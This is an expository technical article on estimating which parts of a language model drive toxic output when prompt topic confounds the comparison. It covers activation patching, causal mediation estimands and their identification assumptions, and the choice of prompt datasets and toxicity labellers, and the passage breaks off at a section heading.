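# Estimating which parts of a language model drive toxic output when prompt topic confounds the comparison

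## Why topic can mislead a search for the source of toxic output

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. Models learn to do this from very large collections of human writing, and some of their output is toxic, meaning rude, hateful or abusive. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use a common working definition of toxic text as text likely to make people leave a discussion. They had six pre-trained models write 25 continuations of each prompt and kept the highest toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.61 for toxic prompts and 0.25 for non-toxic ones. Models further trained to follow instructions scored lower, at 0.33 and 0.09.

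To find the parts of a model that cause toxic text, researchers usually run the model on hostile and neutral text, record what happens inside it, and pick out the parts that behave differently. If the hostile texts are also more often about politics, this comparison picks out parts that respond to politics along with any that produce hostility. Collecting more prompts of the same mix does not help, because the hostile ones will still be more often about politics.

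### How a transformer turns a prompt into text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Every part of the model then reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes these vectors, called the residual stream, as a shared memory.

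A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads, each of which works out how relevant every earlier token is to the present one and copies over a transformed version of what it finds. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) then processes each token's vector separately. If *x* is the vector that enters a layer, and one ignores a rescaling step, the layer computes

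*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

and passes *x*″ to the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector of the final token into probabilities for the next one. Since the blocks only ever add to the stream, the final vector is a sum of what all the heads and MLP blocks wrote, plus the starting vector. That is why it makes sense to ask how much one part contributed.

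MLP blocks break down further, into neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the block as a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(*x*) = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *m*ᵢ = σ(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

Neuron *i* compares the incoming vector with a fixed pattern *k*ᵢ, and a non-linear function σ turns the match into a number *m*ᵢ. The neuron then adds a fixed vector *v*ᵢ, multiplied by *m*ᵢ, to the stream. If *v*ᵢ points towards swear words, a large *m*ᵢ makes them more probable. Newer models such as Llama and Mistral use a more elaborate formula for *m*ᵢ but still sum the vectors *v*ᵢ weighted by *m*ᵢ.

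Here, a component is any part of the model whose contribution someone might want to estimate, such as a layer, MLP block, attention head or neuron. Its activation is what it outputs while the model processes a text, which is a single number for a neuron and a vector for anything larger. Researchers record activations with a hook, a few lines of code that copy the output without changing the calculation. Because a text has many tokens, each component produces many activations, which researchers have to condense. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, average them over tokens. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, take each neuron's highest value in the sentence. Taking the maximum preserves the response to a single slur in a long sentence, which averaging can dilute.

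### The localisation hypothesis

Much of the interest in finding these components is practical. Turning down a few of them takes far less computation than retraining the model, and filtering the output leaves the model itself unchanged. Suau and colleagues scaled down individual neurons according to how well each one's activation separated toxic from non-toxic sentences. On Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, this cut measured toxicity by a factor of 2.2. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 6.24 to 6.96. The scaling can be built into the model's weights, so the altered model needs no extra computation to run. Beniwal and Singh try both temporary scaling while the model runs and a permanent edit to the weights of selected layers.

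The other use for finding the source of toxic output is auditing. Safety training can make a model's output less toxic without removing its capacity for toxicity, so an auditor would like to know whether that capacity remains. Yang and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. An earlier account held that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons. If that is right, an auditor would know to examine those neurons.

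The localisation hypothesis is that a few units are responsible for a model's toxic output. If this is true, toxic output is far easier to suppress and audit. There is a precedent in work on gender bias. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) traced this bias through language models and found the effects concentrated in a small part of the network.

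The evidence is mixed on whether toxicity is concentrated in a few parts of a model. Yang and colleagues took the 256 MLP neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each of four models, set their activations to their post-DPO values, and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced only about 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from activation shifts spread across the MLP neurons. Beniwal and Singh conclude that toxicity is disproportionately located in early MLP layers, but their weight-editing method selected late layers in Llama-3.2-3B, in both attention and MLP blocks, and they also describe toxicity as dispersed across components.

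### A neuron that detects politics

Toxicity can look more or less localised depending on which components the comparison picks out, and topic can distort that selection. Suppose a model completes 1,000 prompts, half of them about politics, and 20% of the completions on political prompts are hostile, compared with 5% on the rest. Suppose also that one neuron only detects whether a prompt is about politics and has no effect on how hostile the completion is.

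| Prompts | Toxic completions | Other completions | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 about politics | 100 | 400 | 1 |
| 500 about other subjects | 25 | 475 | 0 |

The neuron's activation is 1 on every political prompt and 0 on every other prompt, whether or not the completion is toxic. Of the 125 toxic completions, 100 follow political prompts, so the neuron's average activation is 0.80 over the toxic runs, compared with 0.46 over the 875 other runs. A researcher who compares only these averages would find the neuron 75% more active when the output is toxic, although the whole difference comes from the mix of topics.

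The researcher might act on this finding by dampening the neuron with the rule from Suau and colleagues, which multiplies a neuron's output by 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5). AUROC measures how well the neuron separates toxic from non-toxic texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a neuron that is no better than chance and 1 for one that separates the texts perfectly. The politics detector has an AUROC of 0.67, so the rule cuts its output by about a third in every political text the model writes, civil or hostile. The 25 hostile completions on other subjects don't change, because the neuron's activation was already 0 there. The 100 hostile political completions may be as hostile as before, because whichever component produces the insults is still active.

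Suau and colleagues computed their scores on Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, not on a model's own completions. If toxic comments cluster on certain subjects, topic confounds these scores in the same way.

In the short preprint *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (December 2024), Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues name topic as a confounder of this kind of search. Their example is politics, though they assert that it attracts toxic language and do not measure this. They propose reweighting the prompts to remove the influence of topic, and report that toxicity then looks less localised in the two language models they tried.

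Fotouhi and colleagues use terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations. The treatment is whatever the analyst changes or compares, here the prompt, and the outcome is the toxicity of the completion. A mediator lies on a path between them. Here the mediator is the activation of the component under study, because the prompt determines the activation, which may in turn affect the text. A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, creating an association between them that is not causal. In the politics case, topic switches the detector on and also makes a hostile completion more likely through other components. The detector's activation and the hostility therefore rise and fall together, although neither affects the other. To represent this confounding, Fotouhi and colleagues draw one arrow from topic to the prompt and another from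 topic to the toxicity of the output. They aim to estimate the indirect effect, which is the part of a prompt change's effect that passes through one chosen component.

### Active, readable or causal

Phrases such as "toxic neuron" or "responsible layer" cover claims of different strengths. The weakest is that a component is more active when the text is toxic. Beniwal and Singh's scaling method uses this kind of evidence to choose layers. For each layer, they average the activations over 2,500 toxic prompts and over 2,500 neutral ones, subtract one average from the other, and add up the absolute differences across neurons. Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts raises the score, including a difference in topic. One of their datasets, RealToxicityPrompts, is a large collection of text openings with toxicity scores. They split it at a score of 0.5, which doesn't control for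 topic. The other, ParaDetox, pairs each toxic sentence with a neutral version that keeps the meaning, which should remove much of the difference in topic.

Strong activations can also be misleading because a later layer may cancel a highly active component's output, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

A component is readable for toxicity if its activation alone is enough to predict the toxicity label. The AUROC scores of Suau and colleagues measure this for single neurons. *SGM* (2025), a method for models that handle images as well as text, uses the same score and damps only neurons above a threshold. For whole layers, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts toxicity from the layer's activations. Waldis and colleagues found that their probes' predictions correlated at up to 0.83 with the toxicity of the prompt and up to 0.72 with the toxicity of the model's output. Information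 about toxicity was strongest in the first third of the layers.

A probe can predict a behaviour from activations that have no influence on it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may not influence refusal, because earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The politics detector has the same problem, with toxicity in place of refusal and topic as the other concept. They also point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires observing cases where one changes and the other does not. If hostility and politics always occur together in the data, a better probe cannot separate them.

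Researchers test whether a component influences the output by changing it. They set its activation to zero or to an average value (ablation), or replace it with the activation recorded on another prompt (activation patching), and see whether the toxicity of the text changes. The results can contradict what the activations suggested. Waldis and colleagues took a pre-trained OLMo model and skipped layers 2 to 10, where toxicity was particularly easy to read from the activations, one at a time. Toxicity generally rose, by 2.0 points on average and by 6.2 at layer 7, although it should have fallen if those layers produced it. They conclude that information about a hostile prompt helps a model avoid hostile text. The experiment does not fully establish this, because skipping a layer also removes everything else the layer does, but the result is hard to reconcile with these layers being the source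 of the toxicity.

Beniwal and Singh found a similar mismatch in TinyLlama, a model with about 1 billion parameters. Attention and MLP blocks at similar depths had high toxicity scores. Editing the MLP blocks lowered the share of outputs that PolyGuard, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe by 6.4 percentage points, while editing the attention blocks raised it by 4.6 points. Their second classifier, LlamaGuard, instead showed an improvement from the attention edits.

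Even when damping a set of neurons lowers toxicity, it may do so only by changing what the text is about. Suau and colleagues compared their chosen neurons with random sets, and found that damping the random sets raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged. They take this as confirmation that the chosen neurons generate toxicity. The comparison shows that damping arbitrary neurons is not enough. But damping politics neurons could also lower toxicity more than damping a random set, if it pushed the model's completions towards subjects on which its output is rarely hostile. A better test would damp neurons that respond to topic but not to hostility, and would check that the completions stay on the subject of the prompt.

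## Stating the effect to be estimated

To say that a component causes toxic output is to compare that output with what the model would have written if the component had behaved differently. An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to measure. Fotouhi and colleagues chose the indirect effect as their estimand, but several quantities share that name, and topic can distort them in different ways.

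### Nested counterfactuals

Let *q* be a prompt, and let *y* be 1 if a labeller judges the completion toxic and 0 if not. The potential outcome *y*{*q*} is the value *y* takes if the analyst gives the model prompt *q*. The effect of switching from *q* to another prompt *q*′ is *y*{*q*′} − *y*{*q*}. In medicine nobody observes both terms, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Vig and colleagues point out that with a language model the analyst can observe both, by running the same model on each prompt. Completions vary from run to run, so the analyst compares average toxicity across runs.

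To split the effect, let *n*{*q*} be the component's activation under prompt *q*, and let *y*{*q*, *n*{*q*′}} be the toxicity of the output when the model receives *q* but the component is set to the activation it would have under *q*′. Activation patching produces this nested counterfactual directly, by inserting an activation recorded on *q*′ into a run on *q*.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published 2001) explains why the nesting is necessary. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Holding everyone's aspirin fixed shows what the drug does by itself. But no variable can be held fixed to remove the drug's own action and leave only the effect due to aspirin. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken while on it. For toxicity, this means running the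 model on the civil prompt with one component set to the value it would have on the hostile prompt.

Fotouhi and colleagues write μ(*q*, *q*′) for the average of *y*{*q*, *n*{*q*′}} and split the total effect in two:

μ(*q*′, *q*′) − μ(*q*, *q*) = [μ(*q*′, *q*′) − μ(*q*, *q*′)] + [μ(*q*, *q*′) − μ(*q*, *q*)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, which passes through everything except the chosen component, and the second is the indirect effect. For example, let *q* be "My neighbour voted for the mayor again. He is" and let *q*′ be "My moronic neighbour voted for the mayor again. He is". The table gives invented shares of toxic completions.

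| Prompt the model receives | Component set as under *q* | Component set as under *q*′ |
|---|---|---|
| *q* (civil) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| *q*′ (hostile) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Adding "moronic" to the civil prompt raises toxicity from 0.05 to 0.40, a total effect of 0.35. If the model receives the civil prompt and only the component behaves as it does on the hostile prompt, toxicity rises to 0.15, so the indirect effect is 0.10. Giving the rest of the model the hostile prompt too adds the remaining 0.25, which is the direct effect.

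The same table also allows another split. Starting from the hostile prompt and resetting only the component lowers toxicity from 0.40 to 0.20, which gives an indirect effect of 0.20 and a direct effect of 0.15. Chan, Imai and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Nonparametric Estimation of Causal Mediation Effects*, define both versions, calling the indirect effect measured from the baseline "pure" (0.10 here) and the other "total" (0.20). Fotouhi and colleagues use the pure version. The gap of 0.10 between the pure and total indirect effects is an interaction, meaning that the component raises toxicity more when the rest of the model has also processed the insult. A component that only strengthens hostility already present elsewhere in the model could have a pure indirect effect of zero and a large total one.

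Vig and colleagues measured these effects on real prompts. Given "The nurse said that", their model put the probability of "he" at 3.1% and of "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a neuron to its value for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word and kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". Because they measured both from the original prompt, the two need not add up to the total effect. They approximately did, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a non-linear model. The sum of the indirect effects of single attention heads was also within 0.7% to 11.3% of the effect of changing all the heads at once. These results concern gender bias in models of the GPT-2 generation, and the effects may not add up this way for toxicity.

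### An average over pairs in both directions

The effect of one prompt change is weak evidence about a component in general, so analysts average over many changes. Vig and colleagues always changed the prompt in the same direction, from a stereotyped profession to a word of the opposite gender. Fotouhi and colleagues instead average μ(*q*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ) − μ(*q*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ) over all ordered pairs of prompts in the dataset, so every pair counts twice, once in each direction.

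Averaging over pairs in both directions can hide how much a component contributes to toxicity. Suppose a component adds to the probability of a toxic completion by an amount that depends only on its own activation. Changing its activation from the civil prompt's value to the hostile prompt's value raises toxicity, and the reverse change lowers it by the same amount, so the component's average indirect effect is zero however much toxicity it produces. The average can differ from zero only if the component's effect also depends on the rest of the model. In the table, inserting the hostile activation into the civil run changes toxicity by +0.10, and inserting the civil activation into the hostile run changes it by −0.20. The average is −0.05, although the hostile activation produces more toxicity in both cases. Ranking components by how much they contribute to toxicity requires using only pairs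 that run from civil to hostile, or averaging the absolute values of the effects.

### The disputed arrow from topic to toxicity

The causal graph of Fotouhi and colleagues has arrows from the topic *x* to both the prompt *q* and the toxicity *y*. It also has arrows from *q* to the component *n* and from *n* to *y*, plus an arrow directly from *q* to *y* that represents the rest of the model. Topic confounds the comparison only if both of its arrows exist, and the arrow from *x* to *y* is open to doubt.

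A trained model's weights are fixed, so its output depends only on the words of the prompt and the random draws that select each token. Hostile political writing in the training data may well explain why a model is more toxic about politics, but that influence ended with training. Topic now affects the output only through the prompt's words, so if *q* stands for the whole prompt, there is no direct effect for an arrow from *x* to *y* to represent.

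One way around this objection involves the labeller, which for Fotouhi and colleagues was GPT-4. If GPT-4 labels a blunt remark about immigration toxic more readily than an equally blunt remark about football, topic affects the label without affecting how hostile the text is. Strictly, even this effect starts from the words of the prompt, unless the labeller gets the topic from another source. The effect is an error in measuring toxicity, and the natural remedy is a better labeller.

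A stronger argument for the arrow is that *q* leaves out part of the prompt. Fotouhi and colleagues represented each prompt by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that the language model RoBERTa computes from the text. They then cut the list to 25 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Two prompts can have nearly the same 25 numbers and still differ in subject. The model being studied responds to that difference even though *q* does not record it, so topic influences *y* other than through *q*.

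This defence justifies the arrow, but the arrow now represents what the embedding loses, so a richer embedding would reduce the confounding even if the model under study stayed the same. The embedding can also lose a slur, sarcasm or the length of the prompt, and adjusting for topic restores none of these. Fotouhi and colleagues define topic by sorting the prompts into three clusters, apparently using the same embeddings. Clusters tend to follow the largest differences between embeddings, which principal component analysis also preserves. The 25 numbers may therefore already contain much of what the topic variable adds, while neither records the finer detail.

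Compression also makes *y*{*q*} ambiguous. Chan and colleagues' first assumption is consistency, which means that the outcome observed under a treatment must be the potential outcome for that treatment. If ten differently worded prompts have almost the same *q* but different rates of toxic completions, the outcome "under *q*" is a mixture whose value depends on which of the ten prompts are in the dataset.

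### What patching removes and what it leaves

Activation patching removes confounding in the ordinary sense, although Fotouhi and colleagues say that it does not remove the influence of confounders. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain why patching removes it in *CRAFT*, a study of models that answer questions about medical images. They took runs in which a misleading sentence contradicted the image and inserted activations from runs without the contradiction. Once the analyst sets a component's activation, nothing earlier in the model determines it. The arrows into the component disappear from the graph, so the component and the output no longer have a common cause.

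If the analyst patches the politics detector's activation from a hostile political prompt into a run on a civil gardening prompt, the detector switches on, but the output stays the same because the detector has no effect on the text. Its indirect effect is zero, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for topic to avoid wrongly concluding that the detector drives toxic output.

The criticism is right about a different problem. Suppose another component steers the model towards political subjects, where it writes more insults. A civil gardening prompt leads to toxic completions 5% of the time. When the analyst patches in this component's activation from a hostile political prompt, the share rises to 13%. The effect of 8 percentage points is real, but the two prompts differ in both topic and hostility, and the effect belongs to both differences together. A third prompt, political and civil, can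 separate them. If its activation raises toxicity to 11%, the change of topic accounts for 6 points and the added hostility for 2:

13% − 5% = (11% − 5%) + (13% − 11%)

Patched runs that use only the gardening prompt and the hostile political prompt cannot reveal this split, however many are run. The shares may also depend on the choice of intermediate prompt, since a hostile gardening prompt could give different numbers if the component responds differently to insults in political text than in gardening text.

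The conclusions an analyst can draw from patching therefore depend on the pair of prompts. Zhu and colleagues pair inputs that share the same image and question, so they can attribute the effect to the conflicting text, although that text's vocabulary and length could also contribute. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompts of Vig and colleagues changes the gender but also removes the profession, so a neuron that responds to professions could contribute to the measured effect.

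### Assumptions for working from recorded runs

Instead of patching, Fotouhi and colleagues estimate μ(*q*, *q*′) from recordings of ordinary runs, which need only one pass through the model per prompt. In such a run the component always has the activation that its own prompt produces, so the recordings contain *y*{*q*, *n*{*q*}} but never *y*{*q*, *n*{*q*′}}. Inferring the missing value requires assumptions. The effect is identified if the assumptions and the data together allow only one value for it.

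Applied to prompts and components, the conditions that statisticians usually require, besides positivity (every combination that the analysis needs could occur), are these:

- Among prompts on the same topic, nothing unmeasured influences both which prompt the model receives and either the component or the output.
- Among runs with the same topic and the same prompt, nothing unmeasured influences both the component and the output.
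- Among prompts on the same topic, the output under *q* with the component fixed at any given value is statistically independent of the activation that the component would have under *q*′. This is the cross-world assumption.

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the cross-world assumption separately, following Pearl. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, combine it with the condition on component and output. Under either set of conditions,

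μ(*q*, *q*′) = Σₓ Σₙ E[*y* | *q*, *n*, *x*] · P(*n* | *q*′, *x*) · P(*x*)

To apply the formula, the analyst first measures how toxicity varies with the component's activation within each topic, using runs on *q*. They then average these toxicity levels, weighting each by how often its activation occurs under *q*′, and average the results over topics. For continuous activations, integrals replace the sums.

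Choosing prompts at random is not enough to meet these conditions. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally, presented at random as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The mediator was the student's concern for public order, and the outcome was tolerance of the rally. Randomisation made the two groups comparable, but a student's political ideology could still influence both concern for public order and tolerance, which would make the mediator look more or less important than it was.

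The cross-world assumption is harder to justify because it relates two situations that cannot both occur. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that the size of an indirect effect depends partly on whether the individuals whose mediator responds most to the treatment are also those whose outcome responds most to the mediator. No experiment on people can show this, since nobody can be both treated and untreated. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still describes such assumptions as controversial. According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), the data do not determine natural direct and indirect effects without the assumption, unless the analyst restricts the form of the relationships in some other way.

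Some statisticians avoid the assumption by changing the estimand. *Sharp sensitivity bounds* describes an estimand that replaces each individual's counterfactual mediator with a random draw from the mediator's distribution under the other treatment. For toxicity, the analyst would insert activations from randomly chosen hostile prompts. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* describes another approach, which splits the treatment into two parts that the analyst could in principle change separately. One part affects the outcome through the mediator, and the other affects it directly.

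Much of this controversy disappears for a language model. Pearl noted that measuring these effects in people would require testing the same group twice, with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. With a model, the analyst can routinely run *q*′, record the component's activation, and insert it into a run on *q*. Patching thus produces the cross-world outcome without any assumption about it. Fotouhi and colleagues avoid the extra runs for every component and pair of prompts, but they need an assumption that those runs would have made unnecessary.

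### Earlier layers as confounders

The condition on component and output is the one most likely to fail in a transformer. Suppose the component is the MLP block in layer 10. Layer 3 influences both this block and, through the residual stream, every other later part of the model, so it is a common cause of the block's activation and the output.

If *q* is the whole prompt, layer 3 does not confound the estimate for layer 10, because its activation on the prompt is the same in every run with that *q*. If *q* is a compressed embedding, it can. Suppose two political prompts have the same *q*, but only one contains a slur. Layer 3 responds to the slur and passes the information to layer 10 and to later attention heads that write the insults. Among runs with the same *q* and topic, layer 10's activation then varies with toxicity, even if layer 10 contributes nothing to it. Adjusting for topic cannot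 remove this association, because both prompts have the same topic.

Adjusting for layer 3 as well does not solve the problem, because the prompt affects layer 3 too. *y*{*q*, *n*{*q*′}} depends on two values of layer 3: its value under *q*′ when it acts on the component, and its value under *q* when it acts on the rest of the model. Steen and Vansteelandt use the established term for such a variable, a "recanting witness", after a witness who withdraws one statement and gives another. *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014), a study of HIV treatment in Nigeria, notes that a recanting witness prevents identification of the indirect effect even when researchers have measured it. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) describes this kind of confounding as common in epidemiology, particularly when the mediator occurs long after treatment begins. A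 late layer in a transformer is in a similar position, because many earlier layers lie between it and the prompt.

Imai and colleagues discuss one way to restore identification, due to the statistician James Robins, which is to assume that the direct effect of the treatment is the same whatever value the mediator takes. The invented table violates this assumption, because the hostile prompt adds 0.15 with the component set one way and 0.25 with it set the other. There is little reason to expect the assumption to hold in a transformer, since later layers apply non-linear functions to the output of earlier ones.

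Fotouhi and colleagues therefore face a trade-off between confounding and positivity. With the whole prompt as *q*, earlier layers do not confound the estimate, but each prompt produces only one activation, which violates positivity. They compress the prompts and activations to reduce that problem, but this introduces confounding from earlier layers. Patching avoids the trade-off because its two runs provide layer 3 in both of the states that the definition needs.

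Timing may add another source of error. A mediator has to come before the outcome, as Imai and colleagues stress, but Fotouhi and colleagues recorded activations while the models were generating their completions. If those recordings include tokens the model had already written, an insult early in the completion could raise a component's activation afterwards. Part of the association would then reflect the output's effect on the component.

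### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals into Pearl's three levels. A claim is associational if it concerns what occurs together, interventional if it concerns what happens on average after a change, and counterfactual if it concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence at one level does not by itself establish a claim at a higher one. They illustrate the levels with a model's refusal of harmful requests, and the table applies them to toxicity.

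| Evidence | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations (associational) | The component's activation predicts toxic output | The component produces toxic output |
| Patching or ablation (interventional) | Changing the component changes the toxicity rate on the prompts tested | The component is the only source, or the effect extends to new prompts |
| A counterfactual for one prompt | A different activation would have made this completion civil | The same change would work on other prompts |

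Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods allowed. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings, since verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates" can suggest more than a researcher intends.

One of Joshi and colleagues' examples applies directly to "the component responsible for toxicity". Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that it is necessary, because other parts of the model may be able to produce the same text without it. In the invented table, inserting the hostile activation into the civil run tests sufficiency and raises toxicity by 0.10. Inserting the civil activation into the hostile run removes the component's contribution, and half the toxicity remains. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions as a practical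 step, though they regard strict necessity as a counterfactual claim about individual inputs.

Joshi and colleagues are also more cautious about counterfactuals than Vig and colleagues, who hold that an analyst can generate a model's output under any conceivable intervention. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and leave open when patching can answer counterfactual questions. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of change. A patched run shows what the model does with a particular activation inserted, but not what it would have written if the prompt had been less hostile and otherwise the same. To find that out, someone first has to decide which words carry the hostility and which carry the topic.

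Under this scheme, Fotouhi and colleagues use associational evidence to estimate a counterfactual quantity. This is legitimate when the identification assumptions hold, but we cannot confirm from the recordings that they do. Imai and colleagues likewise note that, in studies of people, even a randomised experiment cannot directly test the assumptions about the mediator.

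## Choosing prompts and labelling topic and toxicity

To estimate an effect from recorded runs, the analyst needs a set of prompts, a topic label for each prompt and a toxicity label for each completion. The way the analyst chooses the prompts or assigns either label can create or hide an association between topic and toxicity that is unrelated to the component under study.

### The RealToxicityPrompts dataset

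Fotouhi and colleagues took their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, as do many studies of toxic output. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the dataset from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each sentence with Perspective, a free Google service that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Only about 2% of the documents in their source scored 0.5 or more, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale to get enough toxic ones. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored both halves. About 22,000 prompts scored above 0.5 and 77,000 scored lower. The average prompt is 12 tokens long.

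Sampling by toxicity changes the mix of subjects. If immigration attracts more insults than gardening, a dataset in which half the sentences scored above 0.5 for toxicity will contain more about immigration than the web does. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity varied with the source, though they did not measure it by subject. News sites with low reliability ratings had a larger share of toxic documents, as did pages shared in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined. These sources probably differ from others in subject as well as in tone.

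The sentences were cut in half, and the toxicity scores of the two halves are slightly negatively correlated (*r* = −0.08), which Gehman and colleagues take to mean that the toxicity is usually in one half only. The sampling probably contributes, because a civil opening can come from a highly toxic sentence only if the ending is hostile. The wording of some civil prompts therefore makes an insult likely whatever their subject, and adjusting for topic would not remove this influence. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five of their unmodified models to produce at least one completion scoring 0.9 or more. The innocuous prompts among them tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of".

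The published scores are also out of date because Perspective has changed since they were produced. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228. If an analyst splits the prompts by their published scores, the toxic group will therefore include about 10,000 prompts that the later version rates as non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all text themselves and record the date.

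### Why instruction-tuned models give few toxic completions

Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of how to respond to requests, so the model may answer a hostile half-sentence politely instead of finishing it. Waldis and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often produced stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant". Excluding completions with these phrases raised measured toxicity slightly, but it stayed below that of pre-trained models. Refusals also lower measured toxicity. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a family of large language models, gives an empty continuation a toxicity score of 0 and notes that it could represent a chatbot declining to respond.

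The rate also depends on how researchers count. Fotouhi and colleagues report that between 5% and 8% of completions were toxic, whereas many other studies generate 25 completions per prompt and report the worst. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion in 25 for 48% of the non-toxic prompts in the study by Gehman and colleagues. If every completion had the same chance of being toxic, a chance of only 2.6% would produce that figure:

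1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48

Other prompts and further training can raise the rate considerably. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups, and found that 34% to 40% of the responses were toxic. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured an expected toxicity score of 17.7% for instruction-tuned models and 41.9% for versions trained further on worked reasoning.

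If 5% of completions are toxic, 1,000 prompts with one completion each yield only about 50 toxic completions, which the analyst must divide among topics. Generating more completions per prompt increases this number without changing the mix of topics. Choosing more provocative prompts also increases it but is likely to change the mix.

### Scoring services, classifiers, LLM judges and human raters

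Perspective has been the usual tool for labelling toxicity, but Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will keep it active only until 31 December 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers who label completions with Perspective now will be unable to repeat the labelling from 2027. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but they recommend using these only for historical comparison.

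Hartmann and colleagues also dispute the common reading of a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, which Gehman and colleagues adopt. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. On such a set, a score of 0.9 would mean that 90% of the texts with that score are toxic. If only 5% of all texts are toxic and the scores otherwise behave in the same way, the figure falls to 32%. If 20% are toxic, it is 69%. The same cut-off can therefore be much less reliable in a topic where toxicity is rare.

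Downloadable classifiers at least don't change over time. The most common one, Detoxify, was trained on datasets released by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. Newer "guard" models such as Llama Guard apply a written policy that the user supplies. This makes the definition of toxicity explicit, but its quality depends on whoever writes it.

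A general-purpose language model can also judge toxicity, as GPT-4 did for Fotouhi and colleagues. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), which tracks toxicity by topic in posts about immigration, uses a language model because Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. It cites earlier work in which GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of English text were close to human ratings. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) compares a language model with three game researchers on 100 messages, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.53 between the model and a human, and 0.55 between two humans.

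Human judgement is the standard for checking the other methods, but agreement of 0.55 is only moderate, so a study needs several raters per completion. Human labels are particularly useful for model-written text. When Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgements, they agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 GPT-2 outputs.

### Labelling errors that vary with topic

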